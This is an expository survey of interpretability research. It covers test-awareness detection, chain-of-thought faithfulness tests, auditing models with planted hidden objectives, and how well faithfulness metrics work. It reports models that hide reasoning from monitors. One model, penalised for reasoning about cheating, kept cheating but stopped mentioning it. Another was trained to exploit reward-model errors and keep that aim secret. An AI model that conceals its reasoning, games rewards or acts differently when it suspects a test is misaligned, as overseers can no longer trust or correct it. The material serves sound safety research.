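The most consequential claims in these descriptions concern evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Safety tests would be misleading if a model behaved well only when it recognised a test. Evaluation awareness has no reference value to compare the descriptions with, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the conditions in three ways that should raise or lower it and checked whether the descriptions changed too.

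For each transcript, the researchers described the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's response. They counted the transcript as "aware" if a grader found a reference to testing in any of the 50 descriptions. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

The first comparison was between tests and real use. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the announcement for general readers, reports rates of 26% on a well-known set of coding problems, 16% on a test of destructive actions, and under 1% on ordinary conversations. The grader flagged two of 50 internal coding sessions, and both were about designing evaluations.

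Next, they added a "being tested" direction to the model's activations or subtracted it from them. They had computed this direction from a prompt saying that the model was being tested and a matched prompt that didn't say so. The measured rate rose and fell as predicted on all six evaluations. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. The rate fell or stayed the same in every case, though several of the differences were within the noise.

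Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the rates have no absolute meaning. A transcript counts as aware if any one of its 50 descriptions does, so the rate depends heavily on the number of descriptions. If each description had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 39% of transcripts would count as aware. The low rates in real use suggest that false alarms are much rarer than that. The measure can also be too low. In a test where the model could resort to blackmail, its own output mentioned a test more often than the descriptions did, because the 50 tokens described often missed the relevant passage.

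Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to the manipulations in the same way as a belief about being tested. This is a strong objection to the comparison with real use and to the rewritten prompts, because both change the style of the text. Adding the "being tested" direction partly answers it, because that direction came from a statement about testing. But this is closer to a check of the instrument, like adding a known amount of salt to a sample to test a salt meter. It shows that the verbalizer reports testing when researchers add that direction to the activation. Together, the three results support the claim that the descriptions respond to something connected with tests, but they don't establish that it is a belief.

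### A warm start on false statements

If the reward favoured true descriptions, training should gradually correct an NLA that began with false ones. A 2026 experiment tested this on Qwen2.5-7B. The experimenters used Anthropic's released code, except that they asked Claude to identify each text's important features and then state something related but false. Given a notice about a Latin American textile workshop, for example, Claude said the craft originated in Portuguese fishing villages. A control NLA had the usual warm start.

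| | Usual warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended with nearly the same reconstruction score, although one made about ten times as many plausible claims, meaning claims that Claude Opus 4.8 judged to be true of the text. Reinforcement learning slightly improved the NLA that had learned from false statements but made the control's claims much less accurate.

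A description that contains false statements can still support good reconstruction, for at least two reasons. Even when told to invent things, Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the snippet about the last word is the most useful one for rebuilding the activation. An NLA that learned only from those final snippets reached an FVE of 0.67. The inventions were also related to the text, so the reconstructor could learn what each kind tended to mean.

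Two companion tests were more favourable to the method. In one, the experimenters added the same sentence, calling for the destruction of Carthage, to every warm-start description. Reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 steps, about an eighth of the training. In the other, they had Claude write a love of Carthage into every description. Mentions of Carthage fell to 9% of descriptions within 100 steps and 0.6% within 200. At the end, two descriptions in 1,000 mentioned Carthage, and neither expressed any affection for it.

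The Carthage tests show that an NLA doesn't simply repeat any bias from its warm start. Descriptions have a length limit, and words that are the same for every activation take up space without helping to rebuild any of them. This creates pressure against useless statements, but a false statement that varies with the text can still help rebuild the activation.

The experiment used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the usual number of documents. A false warm start might affect larger models less. Claims from the NLA for Opus 4.6 were accurate far more often, despite its lower FVE of 0.61, but a different judge assessed them, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. Even so, the experiment clearly shows that an NLA can have a high FVE when its text is inaccurate.

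### Identifying a state and describing it

Šekrst and Geld explain why this can happen by distinguishing between identifying a state and characterising it. Suppose a state is described as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words *identifies* the state, and may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. The part about softening bad news *characterises* the state by giving its role. Replacing that part with "the model is estimating the reader's social class" would change the score only as far as the new words changed the rebuilt activation. An intervention could distinguish the two accounts of the state's role, because they predict different effects on the output.

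On this view, the deletion experiment doesn't help, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted only claims about the text, not claims about a state's role. Šekrst and Geld also think that closeness explains the results just as well as truth does. An on-topic falsehood produces an activation nearer to the right one than an off-topic falsehood does, and true claims produce the nearest activations on average.

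Denamganaï proves a related result. Let $V$ be the verbalizer and $R$ the reconstructor, and let $\sigma$ be any reversible rewriting of texts, such as exchanging "Texas" and "California" wherever they occur. Apply $\sigma$ to everything the verbalizer writes and have the reconstructor undo it before reading. Then

$$(R\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ V)=R\circ V,$$

so every activation comes back exactly as before and FVE is unchanged. But someone reading the text now sees "California" when the old description had "Texas". No reconstruction score, however high, can therefore guarantee that a reader will learn the truth.

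The proof shows only what is possible. Training is unlikely to produce wholesale relabelling, because the verbalizer starts from ordinary English, training penalizes it for moving away from that, and the reconstructor starts as a copy of a model that already understands English. Exchanging "Texas" and "California" would be hard to learn and would bring no benefit. These conditions give much less protection against a false account of a state's role.

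Denamganaï also tested what readers can learn in practice. For conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B, a language model wrote short true accounts and then altered one or two claims in each to make fluent false ones, changing "trademark" to "copyright", for instance. A second language model read the verbalizer's description and tried to pick out the true account. The score is the share of false accounts that the true one beats. Since the wording of the accounts can give the answer away, Denamganaï measured a floor by repeating the test with a description of some other conversation, and reported

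$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{floor}}{1-\text{floor}}.$$

For Qwen, the score was 0.615 and the floor 0.563, a gain of 12%. For Gemma, the gain was about 25%. When the reader had the transcript instead of the description, the gain was nearly 100%. When the false accounts came from other conversations, the reader of Qwen's descriptions scored 0.857. The descriptions were good enough to identify the conversation, but they did little to help the reader tell a true account of it from a similar false one.

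This is only partly a failure of the verbalizer. Each description covered one activation near the end of a conversation, and a simple classifier applied directly to that activation gained only 17%, so the activation may not have contained many of the details. The altered claims were also about the conversation rather than the role of a state.

Another of Denamganaï's experiments comes closer to Šekrst and Geld's point, because the descriptions left out a fact about the model's processing that the activation contained. Qwen and Gemma answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, and a second run without it showed whether the hint had caused the answer. A simple classifier could detect this from the activation. The descriptions never mentioned the hint, and their readers recovered little about whether it had mattered.

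### Corroborating a description

The best reply to Šekrst and Geld is that careful users don't rely on the reconstruction score. Anthropic advises reading descriptions for their themes rather than for single claims, and its researchers try to confirm findings by independent methods before fully trusting them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Descriptions of its internal states mentioned Russian long before the reply began. This led the researchers to look for, and find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution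 graph showed that this earlier answer influenced the reply more than the tool's result did. Attribution graphs have errors too, but they differ from a verbalizer's, so this agreement is stronger evidence than two matching descriptions would be.

Šekrst and Geld accept all this but object that independent methods work best for ordinary behaviour and are hardest to find for hidden aims, deliberate deception and suspicion of being tested, which the tool is mainly meant to detect. Auditors can check the descriptions when they have planted a hidden aim in a model, but nobody has a known answer to check them against when a model is in normal use.

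The reply does justify using descriptions to find leads. A false lead wastes some time, and the lead about Russian would have been valuable even if half of the description had been invented. But confidence in each finding then comes from the training data or the graph, and it doesn't carry over to descriptions nobody has checked. A few successes also don't show how often such leads are right.

Šekrst and Geld suggest a routine check for claims about a state's role. A researcher edits the claim and rebuilds the activation. If the rebuilt activation doesn't change, the reconstruction score is no evidence for the claim, and the researcher marks it as unverified. If it does change, the researcher adds the difference to the model's activation, as in the rhyming experiment, and compares the model's behaviour with what the claim predicts. This takes little extra work, because the reconstructor already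 exists. But the rhyming intervention worked only about half the time, even though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues believe the plan was really there, so a single failure would be weak evidence that a description is false.

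## Scoring a model's own account of its reasoning

Most people who want to know why a language model gave an answer ask it, or read the reasoning it wrote before answering. Neither requires access to the weights. But a model writes such an account as it writes anything else, one likely token after another, and nothing in that process checks the account against the computation that produced the answer.

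### Before or after the answer

An explanation written after the answer can't have influenced it, and is instead a claim that certain considerations led to it. A chain of thought is written before the answer and is part of the model's input as it produces the answer, so it may be one of the causes. Anyone who offers a chain of thought as an explanation is claiming that the answer depended on it.

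The same description of a model's reasoning can be false when written after the answer and true when written before it. After answering 95 to 36+59, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the 1, which was mostly untrue. If it had first written "6+9=15, carry the 1, 3+5+1=9", it might well have copied the two digits of the answer from its own text, and the description would have been largely correct. Writing the steps first doesn't guarantee that they are accurate, because a model can settle on an answer early and then write a justification for it, which researchers call post-hoc rationalisation.

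Models can readily justify answers they never gave. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) collected questions that a model had got wrong, told the same model the right answers, and asked it to explain them. These explanations can't describe how the model reached its original answers, because those answers were different. Yet as worked examples in a prompt, they improved the model's accuracy more, on average, than its explanations of its original wrong answers.

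### Planting a hint

Researchers rarely know what caused a model's answer, so they introduce a likely cause themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the answer switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the model's account of its reasoning should include the hint among the reasons for the answer. The score is the share of such switches in which it does.

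Chen, Benton and colleagues ran the best-known version in 2025 on models that write out their reasoning before answering, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) introduces the work for general readers. According to a summary on a Japanese science site, 科学なるほど新聞's *AIの「考え中」の文* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accounts included its use of the hint in 25% of cases on average, and those of DeepSeek's R1 did in 39%. Claude's accounts were about 1.4 times as long when they left the hint out, and they often worked through the options one by one, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

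Some answers would have switched without the hint. Suppose 200 answers switch to the hinted option and 50 of the model's accounts mention the hint's influence, a rate of 25%. If 20 answers also switch to that option when researchers repeat the questions without a hint, the hint caused only about 180 of the switches, and the rate is closer to 28%.

Deciding what counts as an admission is harder. A model that writes "The note suggests C, but let me check" mentions the hint without saying that it mattered. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves hint tests out of its comparison of faithfulness scores because their results are sensitive to what counts as an admission.

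### Omissions and false statements

An account that leaves out the hint is incomplete, but every sentence in it may be true. Suppose three things led a model to option C: the hint, a remembered fact about mercury, and the absurdity of option A. An account that mentions only the last two has a precision of 1, because both contributed, and a recall of 2/3. If it also lists a check of the boiling points that had no effect on the answer, its precision falls to 2/3. A hint test measures recall for a single cause that the researchers chose, and it does not measure precision.

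An omission becomes a false statement when the account claims to be complete, as in "I chose C only because of the mercury". The long accounts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet may be true but incomplete, if the model did weigh the options and the hint tipped the balance. They may also be false, if the weighing they present as the reason had no influence on the answer. The hint test can't distinguish these cases.

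For some purposes, it hardly matters whether an account is incomplete or false. A lender may not leave out a principal reason for refusing a loan, and someone who reads a model's reasoning to catch misconduct can miss it even if every sentence is true. The distinction does matter when correcting the account, since adding what was left out is enough to fix an incomplete account, but a false one has to be replaced.

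### Editing the written reasoning

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning affected its answer by editing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Sun and colleagues use four edits, taken from Lanham and colleagues (2023) and a later study.

| Edit | What the researcher does | Result if the answer depends on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cuts the reasoning off before it reaches an answer | The answer changes |
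| Adding a mistake | Puts an error into one step and lets the model continue | The answer changes |
| Filler tokens | Replaces the reasoning with meaningless symbols, such as dots | The answer changes |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the first part and lets the model continue | The answer stays the same |

The score is the drop in the original answer's probability, measured as a share of the total probability given to all the options. If a model gives option B a probability of 0.90 after its full reasoning and 0.35 after the cut version, the score for early answering is 0.55. For paraphrasing, the best score is 0. A large drop would suggest that the answer depended on the exact wording, or even a private code, instead of the meaning.

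If a model gives the same answer after its written reasoning is edited, it may have ignored the reasoning, or noticed the planted mistake and corrected it. It may also have already known the answer to an easy question and had two routes to it, much as GPT-2 has backup name movers. If the answer changes, the model may be reacting to strange input, since a page of dots is as unfamiliar to most models as a photograph painted grey. Even a clean result shows only that the model used the text, not that the text describes the steps inside the network.

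### Removing the stated knowledge

In 2025, Tutek and colleagues introduced a test that changes the model instead of the text. Suppose one step of the reasoning is "copper conducts electricity". To try to erase the knowledge behind that step, the researchers train the model until it is unlikely to produce the step's informative words. They then ask the question again. If the answer changes, the model was relying on that knowledge.

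The original score is 1 if removing any step's knowledge changes the answer and 0 otherwise. Sun and colleagues added a finer score, the proportion of steps for which this happens. If an account has five steps and two of the removals change the answer, the original score is 1 and the finer one is 0.4.

This test comes closer to the internal calculation than editing does, because a model may rely on a fact without using the sentence where it stated that fact. But the test covers only what the account mentions, so it would never reveal a hint that the account omits. Sun and colleagues kept to multiple-choice questions and avoided mathematics and code, where suppressing a number or a plus sign may disrupt unrelated calculations. Suppressing words carries a smaller risk of the same problem, so a careful report would include a control that shows how many answers change when an irrelevant fact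 is removed.

### Predicting what the model will do next

If an explanation is right about why a model gave one answer, it should help a reader predict the model's other answers. To test this, researchers show one group of readers the model's answer with its explanation and another group the answer alone. Both groups then predict the model's answers to new inputs. The inputs have to be new because an explanation that begins "refused because..." already reveals the original decision.

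Suppose a model that handles refund requests refuses one and explains that the customer bought the item more than 30 days ago. The readers then predict the model's decisions on 100 other requests, 70 of which it refuses.

| Basis for the prediction | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always guessing "refused" | 70 |
| The original request and decision | 74 |
| The same, plus a general guess at why shops refuse refunds | 84 |
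| The same, plus the model's own explanation instead of the guess | 86 |

Readers got 86% right with the model's explanation and 74% right without any, so the explanation removed 12 of their 26 errors, or 46%. The third row is a harder baseline, a guess written by someone who had never seen the model. Readers given that guess got 84% right. Against this baseline, the model's explanation removed only 2 of 16 errors, or about 13%, and a difference of two requests in a hundred could easily be chance.

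The choice of new requests can reverse the result. Suppose the model also refuses everything that costs over £200 and the explanation leaves this out. Readers who trust the explanation will always wrongly predict approval for recent purchases above that price, so they may do worse on these than readers who have no explanation. A test that used only old purchases would not reveal the omission.

A large gain is good evidence that the explanation conveys something general about the model's outputs. It is weaker evidence about the mechanism, since a rule about 30 days could predict the decisions of a model that responds instead to phrases like "last season". The gain also differs from what Dhaini and colleagues call predictive utility, which is the change in a model's own accuracy when explanations are added to its prompt.

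### Training a model on one score

If all these tests measured the same quantity, training a model to do well on one should improve its scores on the others. Sun and colleagues built a procedure called FaithMATE to check this. They used three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions, one on science and one on logic. For each question, a model wrote several chains of thought, and the researchers scored them with one chosen test. They then trained the model either to imitate the best-scoring chain or to prefer it to the worst, and scored the trained model on six measures: the four edits, parameter removal, and CC-SHAP. CC-SHAP compares the inputs that matter for the answer with those that matter for the account.

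| Trained on | Scored on | Cases in which the score rose |
|---|---|---|
| One of the edits | Parameter removal | 40 of 48 |
| Parameter removal | The edits and CC-SHAP | 47 of 55 |
| One of the edits | Another of the edits | 96 of 144 |

The other scores rose in 96 of 144 cases. About half would have risen by chance if training had no real effect on them, so this is a modest result for four tests that people often treat as interchangeable. Training on added mistakes made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that these two tests conflict, because one rewards a model for reacting to changes and the other rewards it for staying consistent. Parameter removal was the most dependable target. The gains were small throughout, averaging 0.020 for the better training method on scales that mostly run from −1 to 1.

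Adding together the weight changes of two separately trained models produced larger gains. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, the early-answering score was 0.12 before training, 0.15 and 0.17 in the models trained on early answering and on filler tokens, and 0.38 in the combined model. The paraphrasing score moved further from its ideal of 0.

It is less clear what had improved. Asked for a good way to improve health, Qwen2.5-7B correctly chose "a spa trip" before training, but its reasoning was that spas might not do much for health. After training, its reasoning included the fact that rest is good for health. The new account fits the answer much better, but that alone doesn't show it fits the model's calculation better. Accuracy on the science questions also rose, by more than 6% on average with either method. Sun and colleagues say they measured how far the tests agree, not whether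 any of them is valid.

Training that directly targets the content of a model's account can make the account less faithful. 科学なるほど新聞 describes a 2025 study by OpenAI in which a monitor that saw only a model's actions caught about 60% of its attempts to cheat on a test, while one that also read its reasoning caught 95%. When the researchers penalised another model for reasoning about cheating, it cheated less but didn't stop, and it no longer mentioned cheating in its reasoning.

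### Faithfulness or self-consistency

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-Consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2024), Parcalabescu and Frank argued that many of these tests measure self-consistency (whether a model's outputs fit together) rather than faithfulness. When they ran several tests on the same accounts, the results often differed.

Hint tests and edits can't establish whether an account describes a model's actual reasoning, because networks can produce the same outputs by different methods. Two networks that responded identically to every text would give the same account and get the same scores on every test, even if the account was right about one and wrong about the other. Parcalabescu and Frank present CC-SHAP as a measure of self-consistency. It compares how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation. If three words contribute 0.6, 0.3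 and 0.1 to the answer, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to the explanation, the cosine similarity is 0.46, so the two draw on the input rather differently. Even a similarity of 1 would mean only that both relied on the same words in the same proportions.

The argument is strongest against explanations written after the answer. A chain of thought written before the answer is an intermediate product of the calculation, so editing it intervenes on a possible cause of the answer. Such edits can directly test whether the answer depended on the text. The argument still applies to the further claim that the text describes what happened inside the network.

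Failing the test is also more informative than passing it. An account that omits a planted hint shown to have changed the answer is incomplete, but the rest of an account that mentions the hint could still be invented.

### Looking for shared features

One response to the objection is to look inside the model. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (September 2026) had five open models answer four sets of questions, in one run directly and in another after writing out their reasoning. They used a sparse autoencoder to convert the activation at the answer position in each run into features. They then ablated the features active in both runs from the direct run and measured the drop in the answer's probability, $\Delta p$.

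They used only questions on which the two runs gave the same answer. The runs shared between 33% and 75% of their active features, but the amount of overlap was a poor predictor of the effect of ablating the shared features. Questions with above-median similarity between the runs were only 8% more likely than questions overall to have an above-median effect. Ablating the same number of unshared features had almost no effect. Ablating the most strongly active features had a slightly larger effect than ablating the shared ones.

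The result varied greatly with the layer. It usually peaked in the middle-to-late layers, such as layer 24 of 28 in one Qwen model, and in Llama 3.1 8B it could change by 0.3 from one layer to the next. A single number for "the faithfulness of the model" would therefore depend on the layer chosen. Changing the autoencoder's settings made less difference, and results from different settings had correlations above 0.8.

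Wang and colleagues interpret a large drop as a sign that the written reasoning is faithful, which probably goes too far. The direct run involves no written reasoning, so the drop shows that both runs end in shared features that matter for the answer, and the model could reach those features in two quite different ways. They ruled out one trivial case, in which the shared features merely encode the chosen option. But the score involves no comparison between the sentences of the account and the features.

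They made that comparison in a few case studies, using automatically written labels for the features. For a question about Chinese folk art, some of the influential features matched points in Gemma 2 9B's written reasoning and others did not. For example, one middle-layer feature had a label about Chinese-to-English translation, but the written reasoning was about the survival of folk art. Some of what the model wrote also had no counterpart among its most active features. Labels are often wrong, but if these are right, the model's accounts left out influences that no planted hint would reveal.

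### Reasoning that newer models don't write down

Anthropic and OpenAI both reported in late 2026 that their newest models can do more without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. OpenAI found that when GPT-6 Astra misbehaved, its chain of thought contained less "incriminating information" than those of earlier models, according to the model's safety report, as quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*.

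*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and co-authors at OpenAI, 2026) reports that models reason better without writing when their initial training leaves them with lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what its chain of thought contains, as can training on text that other models wrote. Pachocki and co-authors expect written reasoning to become a poorer basis for monitoring as models improve. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence on perplexity and calls on all the leading companies to publish how perplexity relates to the length of task their models can do without written reasoning.

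A model that can reason silently doesn't necessarily do so on a given question, and Pachocki and co-authors call their two measures imperfect proxies. The result for Astra is more direct, because it concerns what the model actually left out. Together, these findings make old scores a poor guide to new models. The 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes a model from early 2025, and its successors' scores could be similar, higher or lower. The findings also affect what researchers can learn by editing a model's reasoning. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning will often keep its answer when researchers cut that reasoning short, and the low score will then be correct, because the answer didn't depend on the text. To learn what the answer did depend on, researchers have to examine the activations, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did when they looked for signs that Claude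 Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but never wrote this down.

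## Testing the scores on networks whose workings are known

Researchers can test a faithfulness score, or a method of finding explanations, on a known-answer network, which is built or trained so that its makers know the correct explanation of some behaviour in advance. They make these networks by compiling a program into weights, training a network to contain a chosen circuit, or training a language model to have a hidden aim. In general, the more closely such a network resembles an ordinary one, the less researchers know about it for certain.

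### Programs compiled into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. One of its example programs calculates, at each position in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the tokens x, a, c, x, the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, an MLP layer outputs 1 for each "x" and 0 for every other token, and an attention head then averages these numbers over the current and earlier positions. Researchers can test a circuit-finding method by checking whether it identifies these two parts.

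The role of every weight in a compiled network is certain, because no training took place. Researchers presume that a method that works on such a network will also work on a trained one. Compiled networks are unusually tidy, with mostly zero weights and a separate place in the activation for each variable, so a method could succeed just by exploiting this tidiness. Lindner and colleagues therefore call such tests "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". They also mention the opposite risk, that a method may depend on a property of trained networks that compiled ones lack.

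One attempt to make the compiled networks more realistic added a trained compression step that packs their variables into fewer numbers. The counting network shrank from 14 numbers per position to 6 without getting worse at its task. A sorting network also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. The compiled version had stored each token's target position by putting a 1 in one of several slots, while the compressed version seems to have used the size of a single number. It still sorted by working out target positions, but the compiler's labels no longer described exactly how it stored them.

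Even an exactly labelled network may have more than one correct explanation. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of explanations that fitted a tiny XOR network, so a method that doesn't return the original program may still have found an equivalent description.

### Networks trained to contain a circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers to contain circuits they had chosen beforehand. The circuits for 85 of them come from Tracr programs, and the last circuit is a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit.

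The training uses interchange interventions to create a mechanism instead of testing for one. At each step, the researchers swap a value in the program and the matching activation in the network, then adjust the weights to make the network's output match the program's. However, parts outside the circuit can still affect the output. For instance, one part could add a quantity that another subtracts, so that the two would cancel in normal running but swapping either alone would change the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap activations outside the circuit and penalise any change in the output. They trained their 16 main networks until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on held-out data.

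These networks certainly pass those swaps on those inputs. The claim that they contain only the intended circuit is an inference, and one of the checks casts some doubt on it. With mean ablation, only the parts in the circuit affected the output, but with zero ablation other parts did too. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean the circuits are "not entirely true", though they add that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. The training does allow a part outside the circuit to contribute a constant amount, which zeroing would remove, as it did with Yavuz's "capital-city" neurons.

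Gupta and colleagues used the benchmark to measure the chance that a method ranks a connection from the true circuit above one from outside it. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which parts to switch off (p ≈ 0.0004), although the two had scored about the same on circuits that people had traced by hand. ACDC was statistically indistinguishable from EAP-IG, while EAP, a simpler gradient method, did poorly.

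Some of these differences may come from the way the networks were made. Their gradients were very small, possibly because training had continued until every swap succeeded, and both EAP and subnetwork probing rely on gradients. Gupta and colleagues describe their benchmark as a worst-case analysis, arguing that a method that fails on networks this small will not give faithful results on the largest language models. But a method that failed because of something unusual in the training might still work on those models.

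### A model with a hidden aim

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted an aim in a far larger model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Developers often train language models using scores from a reward model, a second network that imitates how people judge answers. Marks and colleagues invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They trained Haiku on made-up documents about these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and keep its aim secret.

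The model went on to exploit the other 5, along with new errors it read about in a prompt. It exploited these much less when the researchers left out the made-up documents. This is strong evidence that it had learned a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models rate highly, rather than just 47 separate habits.

The training data and rewards are known, but the model's objective is inferred from its behaviour. Marks and colleagues say that a model has an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing it in a wide variety of settings, including unfamiliar ones. Nobody knows which weights or activations produce that behaviour. The model can therefore be used to check an explanation of what it is trying to do, but not a proposed circuit or a description of a single activation.

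Four teams then audited the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that had its training data all found the aim. One researcher found it fastest, in 90 minutes, using a sparse autoencoder. A team that wasn't allowed to use autoencoders needed 10 researcher-hours. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and it failed after more than 70 researcher-hours.

A later baseline showed that the 90-minute result was weak evidence that the autoencoder had revealed anything hidden inside the model. The researcher had found the key feature with the prompt "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors." Marks and colleagues used a small, separate model to search the training data for text with a similar meaning to that prompt, and one of the made-up documents ranked 20th. This search does not use the audited model at all. The autoencoder did have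 some advantage, since it also worked in cases where the search failed, such as when the prompt was only a conversation in which the model put chocolate in a recipe.

### Auditing with text descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a model trained in the same way to test natural language autoencoders (NLAs). They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 audit the model by questioning it and writing a report, and they varied the tools and data the auditor had. A report succeeded only if it established that the model knew about reward models' errors as a documented phenomenon; listing odd habits was not enough.

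Anthropic reports that auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Auditors without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA's training text didn't include the made-up documents, so the auditor can't simply have been retrieving them. But the NLA started as a copy of the audited model, which had learned from those documents, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that training the NLA drew out this knowledge.

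The NLA's advantage depended on which training data the auditor could search. When the auditor could search only the early data, which contained the made-up documents, searching worked well on its own and the NLA added nothing. With access to all the training data, the auditor did worse because it mostly searched data from later stages, and the NLA helped. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text gave no reliable benefit in any condition.

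These results are probably better than an auditor of an ordinary model could expect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA at a layer where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model errors. Explanations from NLAs trained at a later layer often mentioned individual errors, but they didn't mention reward models. An auditor who didn't know the answer would have no earlier finding to help choose the right layer.

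A success rate of 12% to 15% also means that most audits missed the hidden aim. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and uses a procedure that would find one 13% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 8.8%.

### Telling good explanations from bad ones

Testing a metric requires pairs of explanations in which one is known to be more faithful. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, define the diagnosticity of a metric $F$ as the probability that it prefers the more faithful of two explanations, $u$ and $v$:

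$$D(F)=P(u\succ_F v \mid u\succ v).$$

Here $u\succ v$ means that $u$ really is more faithful, and $u\succ_F v$ means that the metric rates it as more faithful.

They had no known answers for their text classifiers, so in each pair they compared the output of an established attribution method with random numbers, and presumed that the established method was more faithful. They prove that if this presumption is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ for each pair, the estimate of diagnosticity is off by at most $\varepsilon$. The table gives averages over three datasets for two classifiers.

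| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 77% | 76% |
| Sufficiency | 74% | 75% |
| Monotonicity (does the score rise as more important words return?) | 73% | 75% |
| Correlation between importance and the effect of removing each word | 67% | 71% |
| Fraction of words removed before the decision changes | 68% | 64% |
| Whether removing the top word changes the decision | 8% | 10% |

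Choosing at random would score 50%. The last metric scores lower because ties count as failures, not because it is really worse than chance. It gives most pairs a tie, since removing one word seldom changes a decision.

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which were also quick to calculate. But 77% is not very impressive when the alternative is random numbers, and a metric that can usually separate explanations from noise may still not show which of two serious explanations is better. The test is also slightly circular, because one of the established methods is a form of occlusion, which scores words by removing them, much as comprehensiveness does.

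Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, used logistic regression, where the correct explanation is known because each input's contribution is its value multiplied by a known weight. They shuffled a growing share of the correct explanations, so that those cases had explanations belonging to other cases. A sound metric's scores should get steadily worse as this share grows.

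Only one of the three metrics fell steadily as the explanations got worse, and it works much like a deletion curve. Another metric, which makes small random changes to the top few inputs and measures how far the output moves, did not fall steadily. The third measures how similar an explanation is to the other candidates, and it hardly changed until half of the explanations were wrong. Barr and colleagues point out that this metric would probably give a poor explanation the best score if most of the candidates were poor. On real datasets, where the correct explanations were unknown, the three metrics agreed little about which explanations were best.

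In 2025, Zaman and Srivastava extended diagnosticity to explanations written by language models, in a test they call causal diagnosticity. They edit a fact stored in the model so that they know which of two explanations is faithful. For example, they might edit a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome and then ask what country the tower is in. "Italy, because it is in Rome" would be faithful, and "Italy, because it is in Milan" would not, although both support the same answer. The filler-token test was the most diagnostic overall, but the results varied with the task and the model. Graded scores usually did better than yes-or-no ones. Causal diagnosticity depends on the edit changing what the model relies on, not just what it tends to write.

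### Consistency across inputs and runs

A metric should also give consistent results. In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues applied reliability tests from psychology to metrics for image attributions. Among other things, they checked whether a metric ranked the attribution methods in the same order from one image to the next, and whether metrics meant to measure the same quantity agreed. The metrics were often unreliable, and details such as what replaced the removed pixels could change the result substantially.

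An inconsistent metric may still be good enough for comparing methods over a large dataset. If one method scores higher than another on 55% of images, a few thousand images will show which is better on average. But the same metric is hardly better than chance for deciding which of two explanations of a single image to trust.

Repeated runs on the same model can also give different results. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran an automated auditor 16 times with each set of tools on models with planted behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation. The auditor identified this in 1 of 16 runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 8 of 16 when it also had features from a sparse autoencoder. Even with a difference this large, a single run with each set of tools would have shown no difference half of the time.

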